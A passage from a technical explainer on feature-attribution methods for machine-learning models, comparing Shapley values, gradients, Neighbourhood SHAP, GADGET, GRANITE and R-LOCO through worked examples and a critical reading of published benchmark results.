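If a network behaves differently in 1% of a neighbourhood, 300 random queries will all miss that part about 5% of the time. With 30,000 queries, the same risk applies to behaviour that occupies 0.01% of the neighbourhood. An auditor who needs a guarantee for every possible input has to analyse the weights instead, and someone who has only the printed scores can neither query the network nor analyse its weights.

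### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask for much less than a correct verdict, only that an explanation should rule out something about the model's other predictions.

The user starts with a class of models that might be in use, such as all decision trees. The prediction at x₀ narrows this class to the models that make the same prediction there, and the explanation narrows it further to those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of other cases, some model that matches the prediction at x₀ makes predictions on the sample that no model matching both the prediction and the explanation can reproduce. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

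Excluding some models is not enough. A decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, and observing a zero gradient at x₀ excludes trees with a split exactly there. But one can shift such a split slightly without changing any prediction in the sample, so the user has learned nothing useful.

| Explanation | Possible models | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Linear functions | Yes |
| Gradient | Linear functions with tiny wiggles | No |
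| Gradient | Piecewise linear functions on a known grid | Yes |
| Marginal SHAP | Trees of bounded depth | Yes |
| Marginal SHAP | Trees of any depth | No |
| Marginal SHAP | Sums of one-feature trees of any depth | No |

The gradient and one prediction fully determine a linear function. A wiggly function can differ from a linear one by less than some small ε, and so look the same on an ordinary plot, yet have completely different slopes. For example, adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. The gradient at x₀ may then reflect only the added sine term.

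The known-grid result matters most for ReLU networks. If the user knows which region x₀ lies in, the gradient and the prediction determine the formula throughout that region, and some of the sampled cases may fall inside it. A ReLU network's regions are not known in advance, but the methods that extract a region's sides provide this information. Günther and colleagues similarly point out that a smooth function's gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius and a limit on how quickly the gradient can change within that radius.

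### Why SHAP becomes uninformative for deep trees

A marginal Shapley value uses the model's output on mixed inputs, and every mixed input except a pure background case shares at least one exact value with x₀. So the scores depend only on the average prediction and the outputs at points that share a coordinate with x₀. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn applicant will share no exact value with the one being explained. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore have a tiny leaf around each sampled applicant, with any output there. One more leaf, well away from all of them, can restore the average prediction, so that every score at x₀ stays the same.

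A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and a large enough sample can use all of them, which largely determines the average prediction. The user already knows this average because, by efficiency, it equals f(x₀) minus the sum of the scores. The user can therefore rule out predictions that imply a different average. Efficiency makes SHAP informative here because it ties the scores to the model's average prediction, so they are not purely local.

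The result for sums of one-feature trees is the most damaging to SHAP, because those are the models it handles best. In these models, the score of feature j is exactly that feature's own term at x₀ minus the term's average. But the score describes the term only at x₀, and a deep tree's output can change by any amount at the next value.

Correlation between features can also make SHAP uninformative. Günther and colleagues consider functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid. SHAP is informative about these functions if the data cover the whole grid. It becomes uninformative if all the data lie on the diagonal, where the two features are equal, and only functions with an average of zero are considered. This is because one can produce any desired scores by changing a function's values in cells off the diagonal, where there are no data.

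### Are these only worst cases?

An obvious objection to the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues and of Günther and colleagues is that they concern whole classes of models. They show that some model with the same scores behaves differently, but a lender's trained network is one particular model and may be nothing like that one. Few lenders have a network in which a higher income helps an applicant up to a point and then hurts.

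The reply is right within limits, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that the outputs of 49% of the networks in use always rise with income, 49% always fall, and the other 2% are bent, half of them like the falling model in the table and half its mirror image. Before seeing a score, the user has an even chance of guessing the local direction. After seeing a positive score, a user who guesses "rising" is right 98% of the time. Both theorems still hold, because the bent models are in the class and a worst-case result doesn't depend on how rare they are. An explanation that is uninformative in the sense of Günther and colleagues can therefore be very good evidence. They leave an extension to high-probability conclusions for future work, and they say that their results do not make such explanations wrong or useless. For exploring data or debugging code, an occasional wrong conclusion may do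 little harm.

But the 98% came from the assumed mix of networks, not from the score. Someone who reads a positive score as "more income would help" is assuming that the network is simple, and the score is no evidence of that. To settle the matter for practice, we would need to know how often trained networks bend like this near real cases.

An efficient method's attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If a network is flat around an applicant and its prediction for that applicant differs from the average, the method must therefore give credit to at least one locally inactive feature. This argument applies to every such network, however simple it is and however it was trained, so it doesn't depend on a worst case.

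In a dispute, the lender also has an advantage over the applicant because it chooses the network, and providing a list of scores doesn't prevent it from choosing a bent one. An auditor who has the weights can test for this using the gradient, the region's boundaries and a few extra runs, but an applicant who receives only the scores has to trust that the network is simple.

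## Attributions computed within a region or neighbourhood

An applicant's Shapley values depend partly on how the model treats very different applicants, because the background data includes them. One remedy is to compare the applicant only with similar cases.

### A background of similar customers

If the background for the switch model contains only customers with negative X₆, every mixed input also has negative X₆. The model therefore always computes X₁ + X₂, and the scores match the local formula: 0.1 for X₁, 0.2 for X₂, and zero for X₃, X₄ and X₆.

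X₆ loses its score of −0.35 because the model applies the same formula to everyone in the new background. A new customer with excellent savings would correctly see that her savings had no effect, but she would no longer learn that this was because she is new.

This remedy requires knowing which customers to leave out of the background. An auditor with a ReLU network's weights could keep only the background rows that share the applicant's activation pattern, although inputs that mix the applicant's values with those of a background row might still cross a slanted region boundary. There may also be no such rows. Sudjianto and colleagues found almost as many regions in a credit network as there were training applicants, so most applicants would have only themselves as background, and all their scores would be zero.

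### Weighting the background by distance

Neighbourhood SHAP, which *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* introduced, needs no knowledge of the regions. It keeps the whole background but gives more weight to cases close to the applicant. The value function becomes

v(S) = Σ wₗ f(x_S, rₗ) / Σ wₗ, with wₗ = exp(−Dₗ² / σ²),

where rₗ holds background case l's values for the unrevealed features and Dₗ is its distance from the applicant on those features. The bandwidth σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With σ = 0.5, a case at distance 0.5 gets 37% of the weight of an identical case, and a case at distance 1 gets 2%.

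Only the value function has changed, so Shapley's four properties still hold. The scores sum to the prediction minus the weighted average of nearby predictions. With a very large σ, they equal the ordinary Shapley values. As σ shrinks, they approach zero because the method compares the applicant with near copies of herself.

The paper's main example is a model that outputs 2x₂² if x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, with both features standard normal. At x₂ = 2, the ordinary Shapley value of x₁ is 3.75 for every positive x₁ and −3.75 for every negative one. The neighbourhood score of x₁ instead shrinks as x₁ moves away from zero, where the formula switches. This is reasonable because the only local role of x₁ is to select the formula.

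The results for the switch model at x are less encouraging:

| Background | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers, equal weight | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.200 | −0.350 |
| Weighted, σ = 1 | 0.042 | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.064 | −0.304 |
| Weighted, σ = 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.007 | −0.103 |
| Only customers with negative X₆ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X₃ outranks X₁ at both bandwidths. A smaller neighbourhood makes the ranking worse, and at σ = 0.25 X₃ scores about 40 times as much as X₂, though both scores are tiny. X₁ scores low because the applicant's value of 0.1 lies near the middle of its range, so she has almost as many neighbours above her as below. Their weighted mean is therefore close to 0.1, and multiplying the small difference by the coefficient of 1 gives a score near zero. Her X₃ value of 0.9 lies near the top of its range, where most neighbours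 have lower values. Neighbourhood SHAP therefore measures how the applicant differs from similar people, and a feature with a large coefficient can score near zero because she is typical of them on that feature.

Neighbourhood scores can still be informative. The paper explains an XGBoost model's prediction of daily bike rentals for a hot day, with a normalised temperature of 0.82 against a median of 0.50. Temperature had a positive ordinary Shapley value but a negative neighbourhood score at small bandwidths. The data are consistent with this, since rentals rise with temperature overall (correlation 0.47) but not among days whose normalised temperature is within 0.05 of this one's (−0.08). However, the second correlation is very weak, and it describes the rentals rather than the model.

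Nearby references also make mixed inputs more realistic. For the 60-year-old with 40 years of credit history, any reference aged between 58 and 60 keeps the network's ReLU off in every mixed input, so the length of the history correctly scores zero. In the paper's tests, classifiers trained to tell mixed inputs from real ones did much worse when the references were local. More realistic inputs make it harder to hide what a model does. In another of the paper's tests, a model predicted reoffending from race alone for realistic inputs and from an irrelevant column for inputs that looked artificial. With σ = 0.5, the irrelevant column had no effect on the neighbourhood scores, and race received a larger share of the credit than under KernelSHAP.

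The user has to choose the bandwidth and the measure of distance. Small bandwidths make the estimates noisy where data are sparse, and distances become less meaningful with many features. Changing the bandwidth only changes the weights, so trying several takes no further runs of the model, and the paper recommends plotting the scores over a range. (It also proposes Smoothed SHAP, which averages the ordinary Shapley values of nearby cases. That does not remove distant regions, and at σ = 0.5 X₃ would still score about 0.2.)

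The supplement to *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* suggests also reporting what the local scores leave out, which is the ordinary Shapley value minus the neighbourhood Shapley value. When the local background contains only customers with negative X₆, this difference is 0.225 for X₃, 0.2 for X₄ and −0.35 for X₆. An applicant who received both the local scores and these differences could see which features produced her prediction and that her savings did not count because she is new.

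### Splitting where features interact

One can look for regions that many cases share instead of drawing a neighbourhood around each case. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) do this with GADGET, an algorithm that looks for interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

GADGET can start from a curve for each case and feature. The curve for X₁ shows how the model's output for one customer changes as X₁ varies across its range and everything else stays fixed. Each curve is then centred by subtracting its own mean. If X₁ doesn't interact with other features, all customers have the same centred curve. Interactions spread the curves around their average, and the squared distances from that average measure the interaction. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the spread of the centred curves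 depends only on interactions, and show that the approach also works with SHAP values in place of the curves.

The algorithm then grows a tree:

1. For each feature it may split on and each possible cut-off, divide the cases in two.
2. Add up the spread of the curves in the two halves, over all the features of interest.
3. Keep the split with the smallest total, and repeat within each half.

In the switch model, the curve for X₁ is a line of slope 1 for customers with negative X₆ and flat for the others. The squared spread, averaged over cases and over each feature's range, totals 2/3 for all six features. Splitting at X₆ = 0 removes all of it, while splitting at X₁ = 0 would remove about a fifth, so GADGET finds the switch in one step. The last row of the table above gives the Shapley values computed with the background restricted to the resulting region.

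Herbinger and colleagues tested a similar case with a network of ten hidden units, trained on 500 observations. The target was 3X₁ + X₃ if X₃ was positive and −3X₁ + X₃ otherwise, plus noise. The average curve for X₁ was nearly flat, as if X₁ had no effect. GADGET split the data once, at X₃ ≈ 0, after which almost no interaction remained.

They also prove that if the algorithm may split on every feature that interacts with the features of interest, enough splits will reduce the spread to zero. This can take many splits, because GADGET's regions are boxes. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, if the square is divided into 100 equal boxes, the line x₁ = x₂ still passes through ten of them, and each of those ten contains parts of both linear regions. In practice, users stop early and accept some remaining interaction. MCML's *From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), an article from the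 Munich research centre where some of GADGET's developers work, describes a bike-rental model for which a split into working and non-working days separates commuter peaks from midday leisure riding, and a second split, by temperature, refines the pattern for working days.

### Regions where explanations agree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) generalises this search. It traces the frequent disagreement between explanation methods to two choices. The first is how a method fills in unrevealed features, for example with the marginal or the conditional version. The second is how it treats interactions. A method can measure what a feature adds when it is revealed first, what it adds when it is revealed last, or the Shapley average over all positions.

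At x, the choice of position makes a large difference:

| Feature | Revealed first | Shapley value | Revealed last | All three, within X₆ < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| X₂ | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| X₃ | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| X₄ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| X₆ | 0 | −0.35 | −0.7 | 0 |

GRANITE takes two such methods, measures the average gap between their scores in each region, and searches for a tree of splits that minimises the total. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods differ only in how they treat interactions, the gap is a weighted sum of interactions. The two methods therefore agree in a region without interactions, and GADGET becomes a special case of GRANITE. When two methods differ only in how they fill in features, the gap comes from dependence between the features, so GRANITE can search for regions where that dependence is weak.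 Earlier regional methods each handled either interactions or dependence, but not both.

They tested GRANITE on hourly bike-rental data with three types of model: boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network. The regions came from training data and the measurements from test data. The figures give the disagreement that remained, as a percentage of the disagreement without any splits, with the range over the three models:

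| Methods compared | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual curves and their average | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Marginal and conditional average curves | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |

Three levels of splits remove most of the disagreement and give at most eight regions, so the explanation doesn't become very long. Herbinger and colleagues say the method works best when effects change abruptly, and that smooth changes may require many regions. Memory use also grows with the square of the number of cases.

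However, methods can agree without identifying the locally active features. The earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat beyond x = 1. Its single feature has nothing to interact with, so revealing it first, revealing it last and averaging over orders all give the same score, and neither GADGET nor GRANITE would split the region. At x = 2, with a background of 0, that score is 1, even though the feature's local coefficient is zero. GADGET and GRANITE separate regions where one feature switches another on or off, but they can leave bends in a single feature's effect inside one region.

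*Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* (Tohidian, Hill and colleagues, 2026) also looks for a suitable neighbourhood, an area around the case where the model or the data behave stably. It then estimates importance there from the whole set of near-optimal models instead of a single fit.

### R-LOCO step by step

Amoukou and Brunel propose their own alternative to Shapley values, Regional Leave Out Covariates, or R-LOCO. It drops efficiency and scores a feature by how much worse predictions become without it:

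1. Fit one model with all the features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For each case and each feature, compute how much the error increases when the feature is missing. Each case now has a list of error changes, one per feature.
3. Cluster the cases by these lists, so that cases that depend on the same features end up together.
4. Average the lists within each cluster. Every case in the cluster receives these averages as its scores.

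For a new case, R-LOCO uses the scores of the nearest cluster, with distance measured on the original features. The rule as printed adds up the distances to all the members of a cluster, so it would nearly always choose a cluster of ten over a cluster of a thousand. Using the average distance would avoid this.

R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and predictions, so an investigator with the lender's past decisions could use it without access to the network.

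Amoukou and Brunel work through the switch model with exact averages and squared error. Leaving out a feature means averaging the output over that feature's values while the others keep theirs, so the error change for feature j is

Δⱼ = ( v(all features) − v(all except j) )².

The change for each feature is the square of what the feature adds when it is revealed last. For a customer with negative X₆, the change is X₁² for X₁, X₂² for X₂, zero for X₃, X₄ and X₅, and (X₁ + X₂ − X₃ − X₄)²/4 for X₆. Averaged over all customers with negative X₆, the scores are 1/3 for X₁, X₂ and X₆, and zero for X₃, X₄ and X₅.

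X₃ therefore scores zero even before clustering, because X₆ is already known when X₃ is revealed. A customer with X₁ = 0 has an error change of zero for X₁, even though the coefficient is 1, because her value happens to be average. Averaging over the cluster corrects for this. If the features are independent and the cluster covers the whole region, the score of a feature that defines no boundary is its squared local coefficient times its variance, which puts the coefficients on a common scale.

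But like the scores based on sufficient sets, these scores lose detail about the individual. At x, X₁ and X₂ both receive 1/3, and no score is ever negative.

Clustering by error changes has an advantage over clustering by the features themselves. All six features in the switch model have the same spread, so splitting on the unused X₅ improves a standard clustering, such as k-means, as much as splitting on X₆. Customers with negative X₆ have positive error changes for X₁ and X₂ and zero for X₃ and X₄, while the others have the reverse. Amoukou and Brunel trained a decision tree to describe each set of clusters. The tree for the clusters based on error changes split first on the sign of X₆, while the tree for those based on the original features split first on X₅.

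### Theorem 4.1 and the features it covers

Amoukou and Brunel (Theorem 4.1) state that, for functions that are linear on boxes, the R-LOCO scores depend only on the active region's formula if the cluster used for x lies entirely inside that region.

The paper's own calculation for X₆ contradicts the theorem, which is worded to cover every feature. The cluster contains only customers with negative X₆, as the theorem requires, but the error change for X₆ still includes X₃ and X₄. If the other region's formula were 2X₃ + X₄, the score of X₆ would rise from 1/3 to 7/12, even though nothing in the active region had changed.

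The proof in the appendix is narrower than the theorem because it covers only features that define no boundary. Averaging over such a feature never takes a case out of its box, so only one formula is involved. Averaging over X₆ moves the customer across the switch, so both formulas are involved. The guarantee therefore holds for X₁ to X₅ but not for X₆.

The guarantee excludes only one of the six features in the switch model, but the slanted boundaries in a trained ReLU network normally involve every feature, so the guarantee then covers none of them.

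Even with a perfect cluster, R-LOCO can rank inactive features above the only active one, as the small network f = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) shows. Let the features be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the cluster contain exactly the cases where the ReLU unit is off, so that f = x₁ for all of them. The R-LOCO scores are 1/12 (about 0.083) for x₁ and 1/60 (about 0.017) for each of x₂ and x₃. The scores of x₂ and x₃ are not zero because averaging over either feature includes values that turn the unit on. Tripling the unit's outgoing weight leaves the formula in the region unchanged but raises the scores of x₂ and x₃ to 0.15, above that of x₁.

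The proof also assumes exact averages. In practice, Amoukou and Brunel estimate the models with and without each feature by fitting boosted trees to data from all regions, so errors in other regions can affect a region's scores.

Unlike conditional Shapley values, R-LOCO does not credit a feature the model ignores just because it is correlated with one the model uses. If the model never uses postcode, leaving it out changes nothing, so its exact score is zero. But correlation can lower the score of a feature the model does use. Suppose f = X₁ and both features are standard normal. X₁ scores 1 if X₂ is unrelated to it, but only 0.36 if their correlation is 0.8, because X₂ can then partly replace it. If X₂ were an exact copy of X₁, the score would be zero. So when other inputs carry the same information as postcode, an auditor cannot conclude from a low R-LOCO score that the network ignores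 it.

### Mixed clusters

Clusters rarely match the regions perfectly. If a share c of the cluster comes from the other side of the switch, X₁ scores (1 − c)/3 and X₃ scores c/3. With 10% of the cases misplaced, the scores are 0.30 and 0.033, so the ranking is still right.

Amoukou and Brunel note that the error is proportional to the share of misplaced cases but also depends on the square of the other region's coefficients. If the coefficient of X₃ were 10 instead of 1, misplacing 1% of the cases would give X₃ as high a score as X₁.

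Sometimes the clustering can't separate the regions at all. In an example that Amoukou and Brunel credit to reviewers, the model is X₂ · sgn(X₁), which outputs X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when it is negative. Both features are symmetric around zero, so the model's output averages zero when either one is left out. Both error changes are then X₂² whichever formula applies, because squaring removes the sign that distinguishes the two regions.

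They propose fixing this by adding the signed difference, f minus the average without the feature, to each case's list. The list becomes (X₂², X₂², X₂, X₂) when X₁ is positive and (X₂², X₂², −X₂, −X₂) when it is negative. They conclude that a clustering algorithm can then easily separate the regions.

The list cannot show which formula is active, because X₂ takes both signs. A case with X₁ negative and X₂ = 0.5 has the list (0.25, 0.25, −0.5, −0.5), and so does a case with X₁ positive and X₂ = −0.5. The added entries show the sign of the output, but not which formula produced it. The slope with respect to X₂ would separate the regions, since it is 1 in one and −1 in the other, but someone who can compute slopes can already tell which formula is active.

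In this example, the failure does not change the scores. Both formulas use only X₂, and R-LOCO ignores signs, so a mixed cluster gives the same averages as a pure one. With either kind of cluster, X₁ scores as high as X₂, although X₁ only determines which formula applies.

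## Tests on models whose active features are known

Amoukou and Brunel tested Shapley values on three synthetic models. They wrote the models' formulas, so they knew which features were active in each case and could count how many of those features each method ranked at the top.

### Three synthetic models

The simplest of the three is the switch model. The second has ten features and computes X₁ + X₂² + √|X₃| when X₁₀ is zero or negative, and X₄ + X₅² + √|X₆| when X₁₀ is positive. The third adds two products, each chosen by its own switch feature. The first product is 3√3·X₁X₂ if X₃ is positive and √3·X₄X₅ otherwise. The second is 3·X₆X₇ if X₈ is positive and X₉X₁₀ otherwise. All the features are independent.

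If k features appear in the formula that applies to a case, a method's score is the share of them among the k features it ranks highest by absolute value. Amoukou and Brunel leave the switching features out of the ranking. These are their results over 50 runs:

| Method | Switch model | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
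| R-LOCO, clustering on the inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Exact Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

LOCO, the global method that R-LOCO applies within clusters, gives every case the same scores. In the switch model, any fixed ranking of X₁ to X₄ averages 50%, because each of these features is active for half the customers.

R-LOCO makes few mistakes when it has the true regions, so most of its errors come from the clustering. On the products model, which has four true regions, k-means clustering with 2, 4, 8 or 20 clusters scored between 57% and 64%, slightly better than a method that ignores the individual case.

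The experiment doesn't include the gradient, which would score 100% on all three models by definition. Unlike R-LOCO, however, the gradient requires access to the model.

Leaving the switching features out of the ranking also helps R-LOCO. When X₆ is negative, X₁, X₂ and X₆ all have an exact R-LOCO score of 1/3. If X₆ stayed in the ranking and ties were broken at random, R-LOCO would get 67% on the switch model even with perfect clusters.

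### Checking the 41% by hand

We know the exact Shapley values for the switch model, so we can calculate what they should score. For a customer with negative X₆, the absolute Shapley values are 3/4|x₁|, 3/4|x₂|, 1/4|x₃| and 1/4|x₄|. Multiplying all four by 4 doesn't change their ranking, so we can compare 3|x₁|, 3|x₂|, |x₃| and |x₄|, where each absolute value is uniform between 0 and 1.

How often is X₁ in the top two?

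- If |x₁| is at least 1/3, then 3|x₁| is at least 1, and neither X₃ nor X₄ can beat it. Only X₂ can, so X₁ is always in the top two. This happens with probability 2/3.
- If |x₁| is below 1/3, let t = 3|x₁|, which is uniform between 0 and 1. X₃ and X₄ each score below X₁ with probability t, and X₂ does so with probability t/3. X₁ needs at least two of the three below it. The probability is t² for both X₃ and X₄, plus 2 · (t/3) · t(1 − t) for X₂ and exactly one of them. The total is 5t²/3 − 2t³/3, which averages 5/9 − 1/6 = 7/18 over t.

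The overall probability is 2/3 + 1/3 · 7/18 = 43/54, or about 80%. The probability is the same for X₂ and, by symmetry, for X₃ and X₄ when X₆ is positive. Exact Shapley values should therefore score about 80% on this test, not 41%.

The obvious differences in procedure don't explain the gap. Amoukou and Brunel used the exact explainer from the SHAP package with held-out data as the background, so the only estimation error comes from the choice of background rows. But even with a single random background row, the average score should be 75%. If that row has negative X₆, only X₁ and X₂ receive nonzero attributions, and the score is 100%. If it has positive X₆, the attributions of all four features have the same distribution, and the score averages 50%.

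X₆ may have stayed in the ranking by mistake. In the worst case, it would take one of the two places for every customer. The other would go to the highest-ranked of X₁ to X₄, which is an active feature 17 times in 18, so the score would still be 17/36, or about 47%.

The figures for the other two models are also too low. In the model with squares and roots, X₄, X₅ and X₆ enter their formula the same way X₁, X₂ and X₃ enter theirs. A feature's score is 3/4 of its term's deviation from the mean if its formula is active, and 1/4 if it is not. If the weights were equal, symmetry would make half of the top three features active on average. Giving the active features three times the weight can only raise that share, so exact Shapley values cannot produce a figure of 30%.

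In the products model, each feature in an active product gets 5/12 of the product, while each feature in an inactive one gets 1/12. The coefficients of the two products that share a switch differ by a factor of three, which is too small to offset the factor of five between these shares. If the features are again uniform between −1 and 1, exact values must score at least 50% here too, but the reported score is 44%.

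Amoukou and Brunel do not discuss the discrepancy. Their three figures are close to the 40%, 33% and 50% that a random ranking of all the non-switching features would give. This might mean that scores were matched to the wrong features, but nothing in the paper confirms it. Their text also gives a range of 30% to 66% for Shapley values and LIME, although no figure for either method in the table is above 53%. They promised to release the code on acceptance, but the paper's NeurIPS proceedings page has no link to it.

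The paper also reports that the average unimportant feature in the switch model receives 12% of the total Shapley credit, which is consistent with the exact values. If we leave out X₆, the exact scores give X₃ and X₄ about 14% each when they are inactive, or 9% on average if we also count X₅. So inactive features receive about the reported amount of credit, but this should misplace about one active feature in five, not three in five. R-LOCO's 97% would still beat exact Shapley values on this model, by 17 percentage points instead of 56.

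### Setting the top-ranked features to zero

Amoukou and Brunel also compared the methods on two real datasets, Diabetes and California house prices, using XGBoost boosted tree models. Nobody knows the right attributions for these models, so they used a masking test. For each case, they set a method's k highest-ranked features to zero and measured the change in the model's average error, which should increase a lot if the method is good. They then did the same with the k lowest-ranked features, where the error should increase only slightly.

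On Diabetes, R-LOCO did best, followed by FDT, an earlier method by Laberge and colleagues that searches for regions where different explanations agree. On California, R-LOCO did best for the top three features, and FDT was slightly better beyond that. R-LOCO also did best when the lowest-ranked features were masked.

They also clustered cases by their SHAP values and averaged within each cluster, but this did no better on Diabetes than ordinary SHAP. They conclude that SHAP values contain too little information to identify the model's regions. The two switch-model applicants with identical scores support this, since no clustering of those scores could separate them.

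But these tests cannot show which features a model uses in the active region. A boosted tree model outputs a constant in each of its boxes, so its local coefficients are all zero and no feature is locally active anywhere. Masking can change its output only by moving the case into a different box.

The effect of setting X₆ to zero depends on which of the switch model's formulas applies at zero. Suppose the model uses its first formula when X₆ is negative or zero and its second when X₆ is positive. Masking then changes nothing for a customer with negative X₆, but it switches the formula for a customer with positive X₆. X₆ determines the formula for both customers, yet the test would count it as important only for the customer with positive X₆.

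The test also measures error against the true outcome instead of change in the prediction. If a model relies on a misleading feature, masking that feature could reduce the error, and a method would score worse for correctly ranking it first. R-LOCO's scores are increases in error, so the test measures nearly the same quantity as R-LOCO. The results are good evidence that R-LOCO finds features that help predict the outcome.

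### Three right answers for one feature

Other benchmarks use models or data for which the correct attribution is known, but they define "correct" differently. Suppose a logistic regression gives income a coefficient of 2, and the applicant's income and the average income are both 3 on some scale.

*OpenXAI* (2022) compares explanations of a logistic regression with its coefficients, so the right answer for income is its coefficient, 2. This is local activity, so the gradient must get a perfect score, and it did on four measures of agreement. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also got perfect scores, which is possible for integrated gradients only if the software left out the usual multiplication by the distance from the background.

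*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) compares LIME, SHAP and a permutation method on 20 datasets, using models whose log odds are a sum of one term per feature. It treats those terms as the correct attributions. For the applicant, income's term is 2 · 3 = 6, which is its contribution to the output relative to an input of zero. This choice of baseline favours gradient times input and penalises any method that compares the applicant with the average.

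Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, generate data from known distributions so that they can compute the conditional averages behind Shapley values. They compare attributions with the true Shapley values, among other measures. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from its mean, so an income equal to its mean of 3 gets 2 · (3 − 3) = 0 even though its weight is 2.

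| Benchmark | Right answer for income | Method it favours |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenXAI* | 2 | Gradient |
| Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues | 6 | Gradient times input |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | Shapley values |

A method that is perfect on one of these tests will fail the others, even on a linear model whose workings nobody disputes. Recent work by Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) instead uses sufficiency as the standard, measuring how well an explanation determines the prediction, but it compares their method with LIME and a similar method called MAPLE, not with Shapley values.

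### ReLU networks built to order

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) come closer to directly comparing Shapley values and gradients on ReLU networks. They build small networks by hand, each with one known behaviour, and also train ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on the same data. Two of their tests resemble the switch model.

In the interaction test, a yes-or-no feature c sets the weight of another feature x. Suppose the weight is 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1. For the input x = 2 and c = 1, the output is then 6. Lee and colleagues define the correct attributions by setting the features to zero one at a time, starting with x, and crediting each with the resulting drop in output. Setting x to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0, and setting c to zero then changes nothing, so the correct attributions are 6 for x and 0 for c.

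In the conflict test, c can cancel the effect of x. Suppose x would contribute 2 on its own, but c is on and the output is 0. Lee and colleagues first set c to zero, which raises the output to 2. Setting x to zero then lowers it to 0, so the right answer is 2 for x and −2 for c.

| Test | Right answer for x and c | Gradient times input | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 4 and 2 |
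| Conflict | 2 and −2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |

Which method is more accurate depends on the order of the features. If c went first in the interaction test, the right answer would be 2 and 4. Gradient times input would then be wrong by 4 for each feature, and Shapley values by 2, as before. If x went first in the conflict test, the right answer would be 0 and 0, and gradient times input would be exactly right. Shapley values average the two orders, so they are always halfway between the two possible answers. In effect, use means local activity in the interaction test but is defined by comparison with a reference in the conflict test.

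The measured errors follow this pattern on the hand-built networks. They are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

| Method | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
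| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |

On the trained networks, gradient times input loses its advantage in the interaction test. But Lee and colleagues still compare the scores with the function they intended the network to learn. A trained network only approximates that function, and its slopes can differ from the function's even where the outputs nearly match. The benchmark treats this difference as an attribution error, even though the gradient is accurate for the network itself.

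In the conflict test, gradients did better on the trained networks than on the hand-built ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients are exactly zero.

The two Shapley methods in the table estimate the same quantity, but KernelSHAP's error is more than eight times as large on the hand-built conflict networks. It probably sampled too few sets of features in the conflict test, which has 20 features. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's weakness to fitting a linear model to a non-linear network. That can't be the full explanation, because KernelSHAP's regression returns the exact Shapley values for any network if it includes every set of features. Testing only KernelSHAP would have made a sampling error look like a flaw in Shapley values.

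### Trained networks and noise features

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers on artificial data with 20 features and three classes. Five or six of the features determined the class, and the rest were noise. Each dataset had 5,000 cases, and Katakam repeated the experiment with four random seeds. The first three columns below show the share of the features that determined the class that a method ranked at the top. The last column shows the share of credit that went to noise features in the linear task.

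| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions | Credit to noise, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 89.5% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 6.6% |
| LIME | 91.5% | 42.3% | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| SHAP | 80.1% | 51.5% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.5% | 44.1% | 46.3% | 24.5% |
| Gradient times input | 64.3% | 44.0% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Katakam compares attributions with correct values taken from the function that generated the data, not from the trained network. Each feature's correct value is the function's slope for that feature multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean. By this standard, SHAP beats both gradient methods on all three tasks, which looks like the reverse of what Amoukou and Brunel found. In the linear task, SHAP and gradient times input would both give the correct values if the network had learned the function exactly, so the differences between them come from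 the network's errors in approximating it.

The networks almost certainly respond to the noise features. On the two nonlinear tasks, they classified every training case correctly even though random noise had changed some of the labels, so they must have memorised those labels. When gradient times input gives 30% of the credit to noise features in the linear task, it may be describing the network's local formula correctly. Katakam excludes misclassified cases from the scores for this reason, but the network applies the same weights to the noise features when it classifies a case correctly.

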